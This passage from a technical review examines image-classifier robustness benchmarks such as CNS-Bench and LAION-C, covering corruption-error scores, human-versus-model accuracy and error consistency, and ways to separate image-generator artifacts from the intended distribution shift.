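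Changes in ranking at low strength are seldom important, because the classifiers' losses differ little. At $s = 1$, no classifier in the study loses more than two points of accuracy on average over the 14 shifts. At 2.5, losses range from 5 to 19 points. Accuracy at 2.0 and 2.5 is therefore more informative than an average over all strengths, which includes pictures in which most people can't clearly see the shift.

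### Scores by architecture and training

As a summary, the group uses the relative corruption error, the version of the mCE in which Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error:

$$\text{rCE} = \frac{\sum_{s} \bigl(E^{f}_{s} - E^{f}_{0}\bigr)}{\sum_{s} \bigl(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{0}\bigr)}$$

$E_s$ is the error rate at strength $s$. The published figure averages this ratio over the 14 shifts, and lower is better. A model whose error rises by 0, 1, 4, 8 and 14 points at the five strengths has a total of 27. If AlexNet's total were 40, the model's ratio would be about 0.68.

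| Model | Training | ImageNet (%) | $s = 0$ (%) | $s = 1.5$ (%) | $s = 2.5$ (%) | rCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | labels | 81.7 | 89 | 85 | 73 | 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt-B | labels | 83.8 | 93 | 89 | 79 | 0.686 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 76.8 | 87 | 82 | 69 | 0.926 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | labels, modern recipe | 83.7 | 91 | 88 | 79 | 0.610 |
| VMamba-B | labels | – | 91 | 89 | 80 | 0.574 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels, ImageNet-21k first | 77.7 | 90 | 86 | 75 | 0.722 |
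| ViT-B/16, MAE | self-supervised first | 83.7 | 92 | 88 | 78 | 0.732 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 | self-supervised first | 83.2 | 92 | 88 | 79 | 0.669 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | zero-shot | 67.7 | 87 | 87 | 81 | 0.230 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.2 | 93 | 91 | 86 | 0.482 |

(Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled pictures before fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels. MAE, for example, learns by filling in hidden patches.)

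One of the main findings of CNS-Bench is that state-space models such as VMamba are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. This finding is based on a single VMamba network, which is only about one percentage point more accurate than DeiT3-B at the highest shift strength. The ranking of ConvNeXt and DeiT3 depends on the measure. DeiT3 has the lower relative error, but ConvNeXt is ahead after correcting for how well accuracy on ordinary ImageNet predicts accuracy on the shifted images. Larger versions of DeiT3 usually do better, with relative error falling from 0.747 for the small version to 0.574 for the large one. A similar correction removes this advantage, and the paper concludes that the larger versions' higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet explains it.

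Dünkel and colleagues also conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than extra labelled data does. The table only partly supports this. MAE's relative error is slightly higher than that of the network trained on ImageNet-21k. DeiT3-B, which has the same basic design as the other ViT-B/16 networks and used only ImageNet's labels, beats every self-supervised network in this comparison. The plain ViT is a weak baseline because its training recipe is older. Training recipes also explained much of the difference between ResNet-50s on ImageNet-E and ImageNet-3DCC.

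DINOv1, the predecessor of DINOv2, has the best self-supervised score in the paper's main table, 0.636. The supplement lists its score as 0.676, which would put MoCo v3 ahead. The supplement also lists DINOv1 at 84% for the two highest shift strengths, while every other network loses at least three points between them, so one of the supplement's DINOv1 entries is probably wrong.

A model with lower relative error is not necessarily more accurate, as the two CLIP rows show. Zero-shot CLIP has less than half the relative error of the fine-tuned version, but the fine-tuned version is more accurate at every strength in the table. It starts from a higher accuracy, though it loses eight points and zero-shot CLIP loses six. Zero-shot CLIP's losses might also be small because its web training data included many cartoons and snow scenes, or because the filter removed pictures that are hard for CLIP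 to classify.

The group also tested a diffusion classifier, which adds noise to a picture and chooses the class whose label best helps a diffusion model remove the noise. On a subset of about 12,000 snow and cartoon pictures, its accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 7 for a supervised ViT and 5 for MAE. By contrast, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports better effective robustness for generative classifiers than for standard ones on some of its five benchmarks, such as CelebA, a collection of faces. Those benchmarks test whether a model relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. Resisting such cues is a different skill from recognising objects in snow or cartoon pictures, so both findings could hold.

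### Failures with another cause

Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may suddenly fail on cartoons because ImageNet's classes include "comic book", but they don't report how many of the errors were that answer. A classifier that answers "comic book" for a cartoon fox has arguably recognised something in the picture, as with the leopard-print backgrounds in ImageNet-E. The filter can't remove such a picture, because the fox is still there. Counting these errors would be easy, and accepting "comic book" as correct for cartoons would show how much of the jump at 1.5 remains.

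The CNS-Bench paper also cautions that failures cannot always be attributed to the named shift. The generator's text network learned from captioned web pictures, in which snow appears alongside other things, and each adapter learns the whole difference between a class and that class in snow. Increasing the snow in a picture of a canoe might also freeze the lake or bring the shore into view. Delaying the adapter preserves the layout but does not prevent such changes, so a failure point shows only that the classifier went wrong at that strength.

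## LAION-C: artificial distortions meant to be absent from the web

Web training data is more likely to already contain corruptions that look realistic, as those in ImageNet-3DCC are meant to. LAION-C therefore uses unrealistic distortions. Li and colleagues turned ImageNet photographs into mosaics, broke them into coloured lines or covered them with stickers, expecting such pictures to be rare even in a collection as large as LAION.

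### Why blur and noise may no longer be unfamiliar

The first models tested on ImageNet-C were trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, so noise and blur were new to them. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures. They conclude that models trained on LAION have probably been exposed to every realistic corruption.

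Scores on ImageNet-C have also flattened. The models in the LAION-C study have an average accuracy on it that stays near or above 60% and drops only a little as the corruptions get stronger. *DINOv3* still reports results on ImageNet-C, though, and describes its own model as the most robust of those compared.

Ordinary corruptions still reduce accuracy on other tests. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta and found that common edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes altered the models' image vectors enough to lower accuracy on later tasks. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), strong zoom blur lowered the open model InternVL3.5-8B's score by 12.3 points on MMMU-Pro, a test with college-level questions about pictures. Blur can make a label on a diagram unreadable, and training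 on blurred photographs can't restore it. ImageNet-C's flat scores are therefore a reason to want a harder test of object recognition, but they don't show that models can now handle blur in general.

### Six distortions at five strengths

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small picture of similar average colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
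| Glitched | shifts random rectangles sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 rectangles, by 8% of the width | 20 rectangles, by 200% of the width |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture as short strokes in the local average colour | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
| Geometric Shapes | covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
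| Stickers | pastes 16 × 16-pixel patches of other ImageNet photographs at random places | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | by 50 | by 150 to 255 |

(The paper's text gives the mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but the strongest setting would then have the finest tiles and be the easiest to recognise. They must be tile sizes, as the heading of its table has it.)

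In a picture 224 pixels wide, 28-pixel tiles form an 8 × 8 grid. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the mildest setting and 92% at the strongest, and the shapes hide 62% to 93%.

To make it practical to compare models with people, Li and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair, fruit and tool. They used 273 validation photographs for each broad class, after removing by hand any that showed objects from two of them. Applying six distortions at five strengths each produced 131,040 images. Random guessing would classify 6.25% of them correctly.

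A classifier trained on ImageNet gives a probability $p_c$ for each of the original classes $c$. Its score for a broad class $S$ is the average over that class's members:

$$P(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} p_c$$

Suppose "dog" had 100 members and "ball" had 5, and a classifier gave 0.60 to dogs in total and 0.10 to balls. The averages would be 0.006 and 0.020, so its answer would count as "ball". Averaging corrects for the classifier having trained on twenty times as many dogs as balls, since LAION-C has equal numbers of each. Summing the probabilities would favour "dog" whenever a picture was unclear.

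### Are the distortions really new?

Li and colleagues offer three arguments that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. The paper reports searches of LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions but none for LAION-C's distortions, so the searches support only the part of the claim about ImageNet-C. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web, and the code for Glitched was inspired by a public program for making such effects. If one picture in 10,000 were of this kind, LAION-400M would contain 40,000 of them. It seems safe to assume that the distortions are rare in LAION, but not that they are absent.

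Their second argument is that models score lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. But difficulty alone can lower accuracy. If a program painted every photograph solid black, all models would score at chance, even though black images are not new. Li and colleagues also made LAION-C difficult on purpose. They dropped distortions that models handled easily in early tests, then set the strongest level so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than guessing.

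The remaining argument is based on the FID, which is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Both values depend on the CLIP network used. A strong distortion also moves the features further than a mild one, whether or not it is familiar, so it would be fairer to compare distortions that lower accuracy equally. Since FID compares whole collections, 40,000 mosaics among 400 million pictures would barely affect it.

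Better evidence comes from an experiment that Li and colleagues ran to check that the distorted pictures could be classified at all. They took a ViT-H already trained on two billion LAION images and on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Distortion | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after fine-tuning |
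|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy at the strongest level of Vertical Lines from 19.4% to 90.0%. The pictures still held enough information to identify the object, but the network had not learned to use it before fine-tuning. Unfamiliarity explains the low initial score much better than difficulty does. The checkerboard distortion may have been more familiar to begin with, since fine-tuning helped only a little there. Running the same experiment with ImageNet-C's corruptions would have been a good control, because training on familiar corruptions should help less. Some pictures may still be nearly impossible to identify, since the fine-tuned network scored only 14.3% at the strongest level of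 Stickers.

The paper's figures for two of the distortions are inconsistent. In the summary, the network's accuracy before fine-tuning is 24.6% on Stickers and 64.4% on Geometric Shapes, but in the breakdown by strength it averages 45.4% and 12.3%. The figures for the other four distortions agree. Li and colleagues may have used two versions of the Stickers and Geometric Shapes pictures. If so, the gain on Stickers could be much smaller than the 43 points in the table.

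LAION-C can also lose its novelty as people use it, so Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis. Some researchers already use it to study test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to the test pictures as they arrive. *Back to Source* (2026) uses all six distortions this way. Mosaics are no longer unfamiliar to a model that has adapted to them, so its score should not be compared with those of models that have not adapted.

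### A comparison with people

Li and colleagues recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 sat in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and participants then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Practice rounds used different distortions so that nobody could get used to the ones in the test. Each person classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials.

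The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large transformers that learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures before training on labels.

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ViT-H, LAION | ResNet-50, modern recipe | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 28.0 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
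| Vertical Lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 18.8 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 20.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 23.4 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 64.4 | 21.2 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 24.6 | 7.0 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

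The best person and the best model score within five points of each other on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. On the other three distortions, the best model leads by 18 to 41 points. In earlier studies, by contrast, people easily outperformed networks on distorted pictures.

The human scores are less precise than the models'. Each person did five blocks with one distortion and five with another, so only about six people saw each distortion, and the student listed as the "best person" varies between rows. Each of these best scores is based on about 300 pictures and has a margin of error of about five points. The models had no time limit, and the classifiers among them had trained on ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

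The models' lead on Stickers and Geometric Shapes may also have little to do with seeing the object. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the visible parts of the background. When nine-tenths of the object is hidden and there are only 16 choices, a strip of water is a good reason to answer "boat". The background-only test in ObjectCompose, where DINOv2 was right about half the time, makes their suspicion plausible. Using the background is sensible when the object is out of sight, but it does not make a model better at recognising half-hidden objects.

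### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, introduced a measure of this called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. A $\kappa$ of 1 means that they fail on the same pictures, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. If a model is right on 80% of the pictures and a person on 50%, chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 62%, $\kappa$ is 0.24.

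On LAION-C, the values between models and people range from roughly 0 to 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the best models reach human accuracy differently from people. Examples from the multimodal models also suggest this. When GPT-4o failed on Stickers, it typically named something shown on the stickers and missed the larger picture behind them.

The low values are partly due to the difference in accuracy between people and models. In the example above, even if the model were right on every picture the person got right, they would agree on at most 70% of the pictures, which caps $\kappa$ at 0.40. On the checkerboard, where EVA-G scores 97.2% and the average person 53.1%, the cap is about 0.06. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) warn about this dependence on accuracy in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They also reanalysed older studies and found that the gap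 between people and machines remained, while many differences between models were not statistically significant.

Only one person saw each picture in LAION-C, so there is no way to calculate how consistent two people would be with each other. People who get two and a half seconds with a heavily distorted picture must often guess, and their guesses would differ too. Models and people probably do err differently, but this experiment can't show how much of the disagreement is specific to models.

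### What the scores mean for web-trained models

The LAION-trained ViT-H classifies 51.2% of Vertical Lines images correctly, eight times the rate of guessing, and 69.8% of Glitched images. Such distortions are rare in the training data of web-trained models, so these results are evidence that the models generalise from other images, rather than handling only the corruptions they were trained on.

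It is less clear that web data explains the best results. The two EVA models did best after pretraining on collections of 30 and 38 million images, far smaller than LAION, although EVA's pretraining imitates the features of a CLIP model, so web data may have influenced it indirectly. Two ViT-B networks with similar ImageNet accuracy allow a closer comparison. The one trained first on ImageNet-21k scores 85.5% on ImageNet and 47.1% on LAION-C, while the one trained first on LAION scores 85.4% and 36.4%. The second network divides images into coarser patches, which may hurt its performance, and both had further training on ImageNet. Still, there is no sign of the large advantage that CLIP models have on sketches. Its absence would make sense if the advantage came from sketches in the training data, as the LAION retraining experiments suggest.

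For the 16 classifiers in the main results, accuracy on LAION-C has a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A high LAION-C score is still evidence of generalisation, but LAION-C adds less information about which model is better than its wide range of scores suggests.

Li and colleagues present LAION-C as better at separating models. They report a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C for nine LAION-trained models, against about 10 on other test sets. The larger figure probably includes differences between distortion strengths, which were chosen so that accuracy runs from nearly perfect to chance. The overall scores of the four LAION-trained networks in the main results have a standard deviation of only 10 points. Across 40 models, the rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C have a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.66, so the two sets put about 83% of model pairs in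 the same order.

The training method may matter as much as the data. EVA was pretrained to fill in hidden patches, which is close to the task in Stickers and Geometric Shapes, and Li and colleagues suggest this partly explains its results. All four networks with such pretraining score at least 34.6% on Stickers, while no other classifier in the main results exceeds 24.6%. But the two BEiT-v2 models among them score below 12% on Geometric Shapes. The conflicting figures for the ViT-H show the same odd pattern, so the comparison may mix two versions of the images.

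### Simple visual tests for the models of 2026

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. More recent tests of multimodal models mostly use clear pictures with questions that require more than naming the main object. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models with human scores taken from existing benchmarks. Figures are percentages.

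| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Other five models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 98.9 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |

Rasheed and colleagues deliberately favoured benchmarks with room for improvement, so the 77.0% does not mean that GPT-6 Astra fails to recognise a quarter of ordinary objects. The models have caught up with people in reading and some kinds of spatial reasoning but remain well behind in recognition and counting on the harder benchmarks.

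*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency instead of the highest achievable score. The test, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 easy questions in families of four close variants, some with pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with just over 92% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

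Much of that fall follows from the stricter rule, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general, though this selection was much milder than ImageNet-D's.

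Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, found a far larger gap between people and models on 2,876 questions that three people had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, got 65.6% right, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. It scored 27.5% on counting, against the 82.7% that Rasheed and colleagues report for the same model. The gap may be larger mainly because Su and colleagues kept only questions that people got right and removed those that models could already answer. People do outperform models, but the size of the gap depends heavily on who picked the questions and how.

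Tasks that require looking back and forth are even harder for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 such items, including counting the connected parts of a drawing. In July, GPT-5.5 solved nine of them (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while three people averaged 96.1%. Both models now have successors, and each task has only five items, so results for single tasks are imprecise. These findings are consistent with LAION-C, because a model can pick "boat" out of 16 choices from a few patches of colour and still lose track of its position while tracing a line.

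*MarrBench* (2026) tested ten models on classic vision tasks, such as outlining objects and finding defects on circuit boards. All ten scored lower on the 14 tasks with real photographs or scans than on the 40 with pictures drawn by a program. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the overall leader, scored 40.8 on the real pictures and 73.8 on the drawn ones. The two groups contain different tasks, so the type of picture may not be the cause, but a high score on program-drawn pictures does not guarantee a high score on real ones.

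## Separating the effect of the shift from the effect of the image generator

A model may do worse on generated pictures than on photographs because of the intended shift, such as snow, or because of how the generator produces images. The table compares the nine test sets on properties that help separate these causes.

| Test set | Source of the pixels | What varies | What secures the label | Selection by model failure | Main confound |
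|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNet photographs plus a corruption program | blur, fog, noise, compression, flash | the ImageNet label | no | wrong depth estimates |
| PUG: ImageNet | game engine | background, angle, size, texture, light | a known 3D model | no | low accuracy on renders before any factor changes |
| ImageNet-V and V+ | neural renders of 3D models | viewpoint | a known 3D model | yes, of viewpoints | angles close to the worst case |
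| ImageNet-E | ImageNet animals in surroundings from a diffusion model | size, position, angle, background | the ImageNet label and the animal's own pixels | in one of 11 edits | inpainting and steering |
| LANCE | Stable Diffusion, starting from photographs | one element of the caption | text and CLIP filters | no | changes to the object |
| ObjectCompose | photographed objects on Stable Diffusion backgrounds | background | a mask around the object | for the optimised backgrounds and the harshest prompts | redrawing itself, extra objects |
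| ImageNet-D | Stable Diffusion, from text | background, texture, material | the prompt, then people | yes, of every picture | the selection |
| CNS-Bench | Stable Diffusion with learned class words | style and weather at six strengths | the prompt, then CLIP and DINOv2 filters | no | the same models in the filter and the test |
| LAION-C | ImageNet photographs plus a distortion program | six artificial distortions | the ImageNet label | no | objects hidden almost completely |

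### A simple decomposition

Three accuracies of the same model separate the two effects, at least roughly. Let $A_R$ be its accuracy on real photographs, $A_0$ its accuracy on generated pictures without the shift, and $A_s$ its accuracy on generated pictures with the shift. Then

$$A_R - A_s = (A_R - A_0) + (A_0 - A_s)$$

The drop in accuracy from photographs to plain generated pictures is the generator's effect, and the further drop when the shift is added to the generated pictures is the shift's effect. If a model scores 80% on photographs, 72% on plain generated pictures and 60% on generated pictures with snow, it loses 8 points to the generator and 12 to the snow. Someone who compared only the photographs with the snow pictures would attribute all 20 points to the snow.

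The generator's effect can also be negative, because generated objects are often typical and easy to see. The next table applies the formula to accuracies (%) that Dünkel and colleagues published for CNS-Bench at the strongest setting, averaged over all 14 shifts. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Generated, no shift | Generated, strongest shift | Generator's effect | Shift's effect |
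|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 76.8 | 87 | 69 | −10.2 | 18 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k first | 77.7 | 90 | 75 | −12.3 | 15 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.3 | 88 | 83 | −11.7 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 85.8 | 94 | 84 | −8.2 | 10 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 86.4 | 92 | 86 | −5.6 | 6 |

For the plain ViT-B/16, comparing photographs directly with shifted pictures gives a loss of 7.8 points, less than half the loss that the shift itself causes. In the same comparison, CLIP would even appear to gain from the shift.

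The shift column is more reliable than the generator column, which also includes the effects of easier classes and filtering. To check whether the choice of classes mattered, Dünkel and colleagues generated snow and cartoon pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50's starting accuracy was lower than on the benchmark's 100 classes, but the shifts reduced it by about as much. A fair estimate of the generator's effect would need photographs of the same classes, with the same filter applied to the photographs and the generated images.

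Newer benchmarks still report the two effects together. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and has a language model add another object, an adjective or a setting. A second language model screens out implausible captions, the image generator SDXL generates images from the rest, and an object detector rejects images in which it can't find the dragonfly. Each new round builds on the edit that most confuses a ResNet-50, for up to three rounds.

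The reported drop of about 45% in image classification accuracy is between real photographs and edited generated pictures, so it combines the effects of the generator, the shift and the selection of edits. On the classes of ImageNet-D, average accuracy is 11.77% on the third-round pictures and 19.69% on ImageNet-D itself, but this doesn't show which of the three makes the third-round pictures harder. Generating pictures from the unedited captions would provide the missing baseline with little extra work.

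The same problem affects *What's in Common?* (2025), which tests whether multimodal models can find the objects that two scenes share. Most models did worse on synthetic scenes than on photographs, but the synthetic scenes also had rarer backgrounds, such as green marble, and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck the size of a remote control.

### Artifacts that grow with the edit

The decomposition fails if the generator does more damage to shifted pictures than to plain ones. Let $T$ be the true cost of the shift, and let $a_0$ and $a_s$ be the accuracy lost to generator artifacts without and with the shift. The measured shift effect is then

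$$A_0 - A_s = T + (a_s - a_0)$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on photographs, artifacts lower its accuracy by 2 points on plain generated pictures and 10 on shifted ones, and the shift itself lowers it by another 6. The model then scores 78% on the plain generated pictures and 64% on the shifted ones. The generator's effect looks negligible at 2 points, and the shift appears to lower accuracy by 14 points, although 8 of those come from artifacts.

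In LANCE, regenerating photographs with their original captions did almost no harm, but edits to the background seem to have damaged the objects too. The risk of such damage probably also rises with each round of Sivakumar and colleagues' method. By the third round, SDXL has to generate a dragonfly against a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets and perched on a teacup. The detector removes pictures without a recognisable dragonfly, but it can still accept a badly drawn one.

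Real photographs with the same shift would expose the problem. If $A_{R,s}$ is the accuracy on them, the excess cost on generated pictures is

$$D = (A_0 - A_s) - (A_R - A_{R,s})$$

In the example, accuracy on real photographs falls from 80% to 74%, so $D$ is 14 − 6 = 8 points. A value near zero would mean that the generated shift lowers accuracy about as much as the real one. Unfortunately, researchers often generate pictures because they lack real photographs of the shift.

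A check that takes less work is a control that redraws as much of the picture as the edit does but keeps the content the same. ObjectCompose comes close with its caption prompt, which describes roughly the original background. For some strong models, this prompt lowered accuracy nearly as much as the harshest colours did, while the gentler controls in LANCE and ImageNet-E lowered it much less.

### Adding artifacts to real photographs

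In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of generator artifacts by adding them to real photographs. They added noise to each photograph up to a strength $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, then used Stable Diffusion to remove it. The resulting image shows much the same scene, with more generator artifacts as $\gamma$ rises.

They studied the effect on training by fine-tuning a CLIP model on pictures processed in this way and measuring its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy did not fall significantly until $\gamma$ reached 0.5, but any amount of processing reduced accuracy at telling types of aircraft apart. According to the caption of their plot, any level of artifacts lowers performance, so the ImageNet losses below 0.5 may be small rather than zero. From about 0.6, the processing could alter an aircraft's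 engines and wheels, while a tabby cat was still recognisable at high strength.

Artifacts were only part of the problem with generated pictures. Training on aircraft photographs processed at $\gamma = 0.5$ still worked much better than training on pictures generated from text. Geng and colleagues point to errors of content, such as an Airbus A320 with the wrong arrangement of engines. The generator's effect can therefore be split again, using the accuracy $A_\gamma$ on processed photographs:

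$$A_R - A_0 = (A_R - A_\gamma) + (A_\gamma - A_0)$$

If a model scores 80% on photographs, 77% on processed photographs and 72% on pictures generated from text, about 3 points of the 8-point drop come from artifacts and 5 from differences in content. The controls in LANCE and ImageNet-E measure only the artifacts, which is enough for edited photographs but not for sets such as ImageNet-D, whose pictures are generated entirely from text.

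A strength of 0.5 is not a safe limit for test pictures, because a model that trains on thousands of slightly damaged pictures can learn to ignore the damage, while a classifier under test has not had that training. The same procedure would still work for testing. Researchers could process ImageNet validation photographs at several strengths, plot each classifier's accuracy, and have people check the labels at high strengths.

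### Training a detector to find the artifacts

Another approach is to train a network to tell generated pictures from real ones. If the network does no better than guessing, artifacts are less likely to explain a classifier's errors. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random generated picture a higher "generated" score than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

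Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) used this test on chest X-rays in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*. Their diffusion model changes features associated with a patient's self-reported race and is meant to preserve signs of disease. For each pair of original and target groups, they trained a ResNet-101 to distinguish 2,500 real X-rays from 2,500 generated ones, holding back a tenth for testing. The ResNet's AUC was 0.51 to 0.52 when the diffusion model regenerated X-rays without changing the group, and 0.54 to 0.58 when it changed the group.

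Ma and colleagues attribute the higher values to leftover features of the original group rather than to artifacts. Either explanation would be a problem for a robustness test, because the edited pictures contain something that real pictures of the target group lack. With about 500 test pictures per comparison, a single gap of 0.03 could be chance, but all six changes scored higher than all three regenerations. A detector test should therefore use the edited pictures, since a pass on unedited ones is little evidence about the edits.

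Generated colour pictures usually contain detectable traces of the generator that made them. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a classifier identified which of four generators had made a picture with 100% accuracy, even after heavy blurring. People are much worse at this. The 24 participants in *TRIG* (2026) could reliably tell real textures from generated ones but struggled to tell eight generators apart. Human ratings of realism, like those for LANCE, are therefore a poor test for traces specific to one generator.

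A high AUC doesn't prove that artifacts lower classification accuracy, since a detector learns traces that a classifier may ignore. The detector may also rely on something other than artifacts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, warn that detectors pick up differences in subject, size and file format when real and generated pictures come from different sources. A fairer comparison pairs each photograph with its reconstruction, saved at the same size and in the same format.

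Even then, the detector has to train on pictures made by a process like the one it will check. Li and colleagues trained one detector on photographs passed through Stable Diffusion's image compressor and another on photographs restored by SRGAN, which belongs to an older family of generators. The first worked better on pictures from diffusion models, and the second worked better on pictures from the older family. To check ImageNet-E, for example, a detector would need to train on pictures made with ImageNet-E's own editing program.

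### Repeating the test with other generators

If a classifier fails on one generator's snow pictures but not on another's, the snow is probably not the whole cause. Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) provide images for such comparisons in *GenSyn10*. They gave the same prompts to three recent generators, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, to make 60,000 small pictures of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, an older collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs. They reserved a fourth generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for testing detectors.

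Seventeen detectors trained on the first three generators were 97.3% to 99.9% accurate on new pictures from them. On the fourth generator, accuracy fell to between 79.2% and 96.1%, mostly because the detectors accepted generated pictures as real. The AUC never fell below 0.98, so the detectors still ranked nearly all generated pictures as more suspicious than real ones and mainly needed a different cut-off. Some of the traces they rely on must be common to all four generators, or come from the way Khan and colleagues shrank the pictures. Switching generators would not reveal how these shared traces affect a classifier.

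The choice of generator can still change a score a great deal. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, compared pictures from two versions of Google's image generator with photographs that people had chosen. Vision-language models scored nearly the same on the newer version's pictures as on the photographs, with an average difference of −1.7%, but over 21% lower on the older version's pictures. ImageNet-D and CNS-Bench used versions of Stable Diffusion older than either Google version.

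Images from newer generators are not closer to photographs in every respect. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports accuracies (%) for ResNet-50s trained on images from different generators.

| Training pictures | Tested on real pictures | Tested on the same generator's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
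| SDXL | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 28.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen | 9.9 | 97.9 |

Pictures from the Qwen generator were very easy to tell apart by class, but a network trained on them could hardly recognise real objects. This may not contradict the *BLEnD-Vis* result, because a question about a picture needs one clear example of the object, while training needs the variety found in photographs. For a robustness test, a generator whose pictures look better may produce unshifted pictures that are too easy to classify, which makes the unshifted baseline even more important.

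### Whether generated pictures rank models correctly

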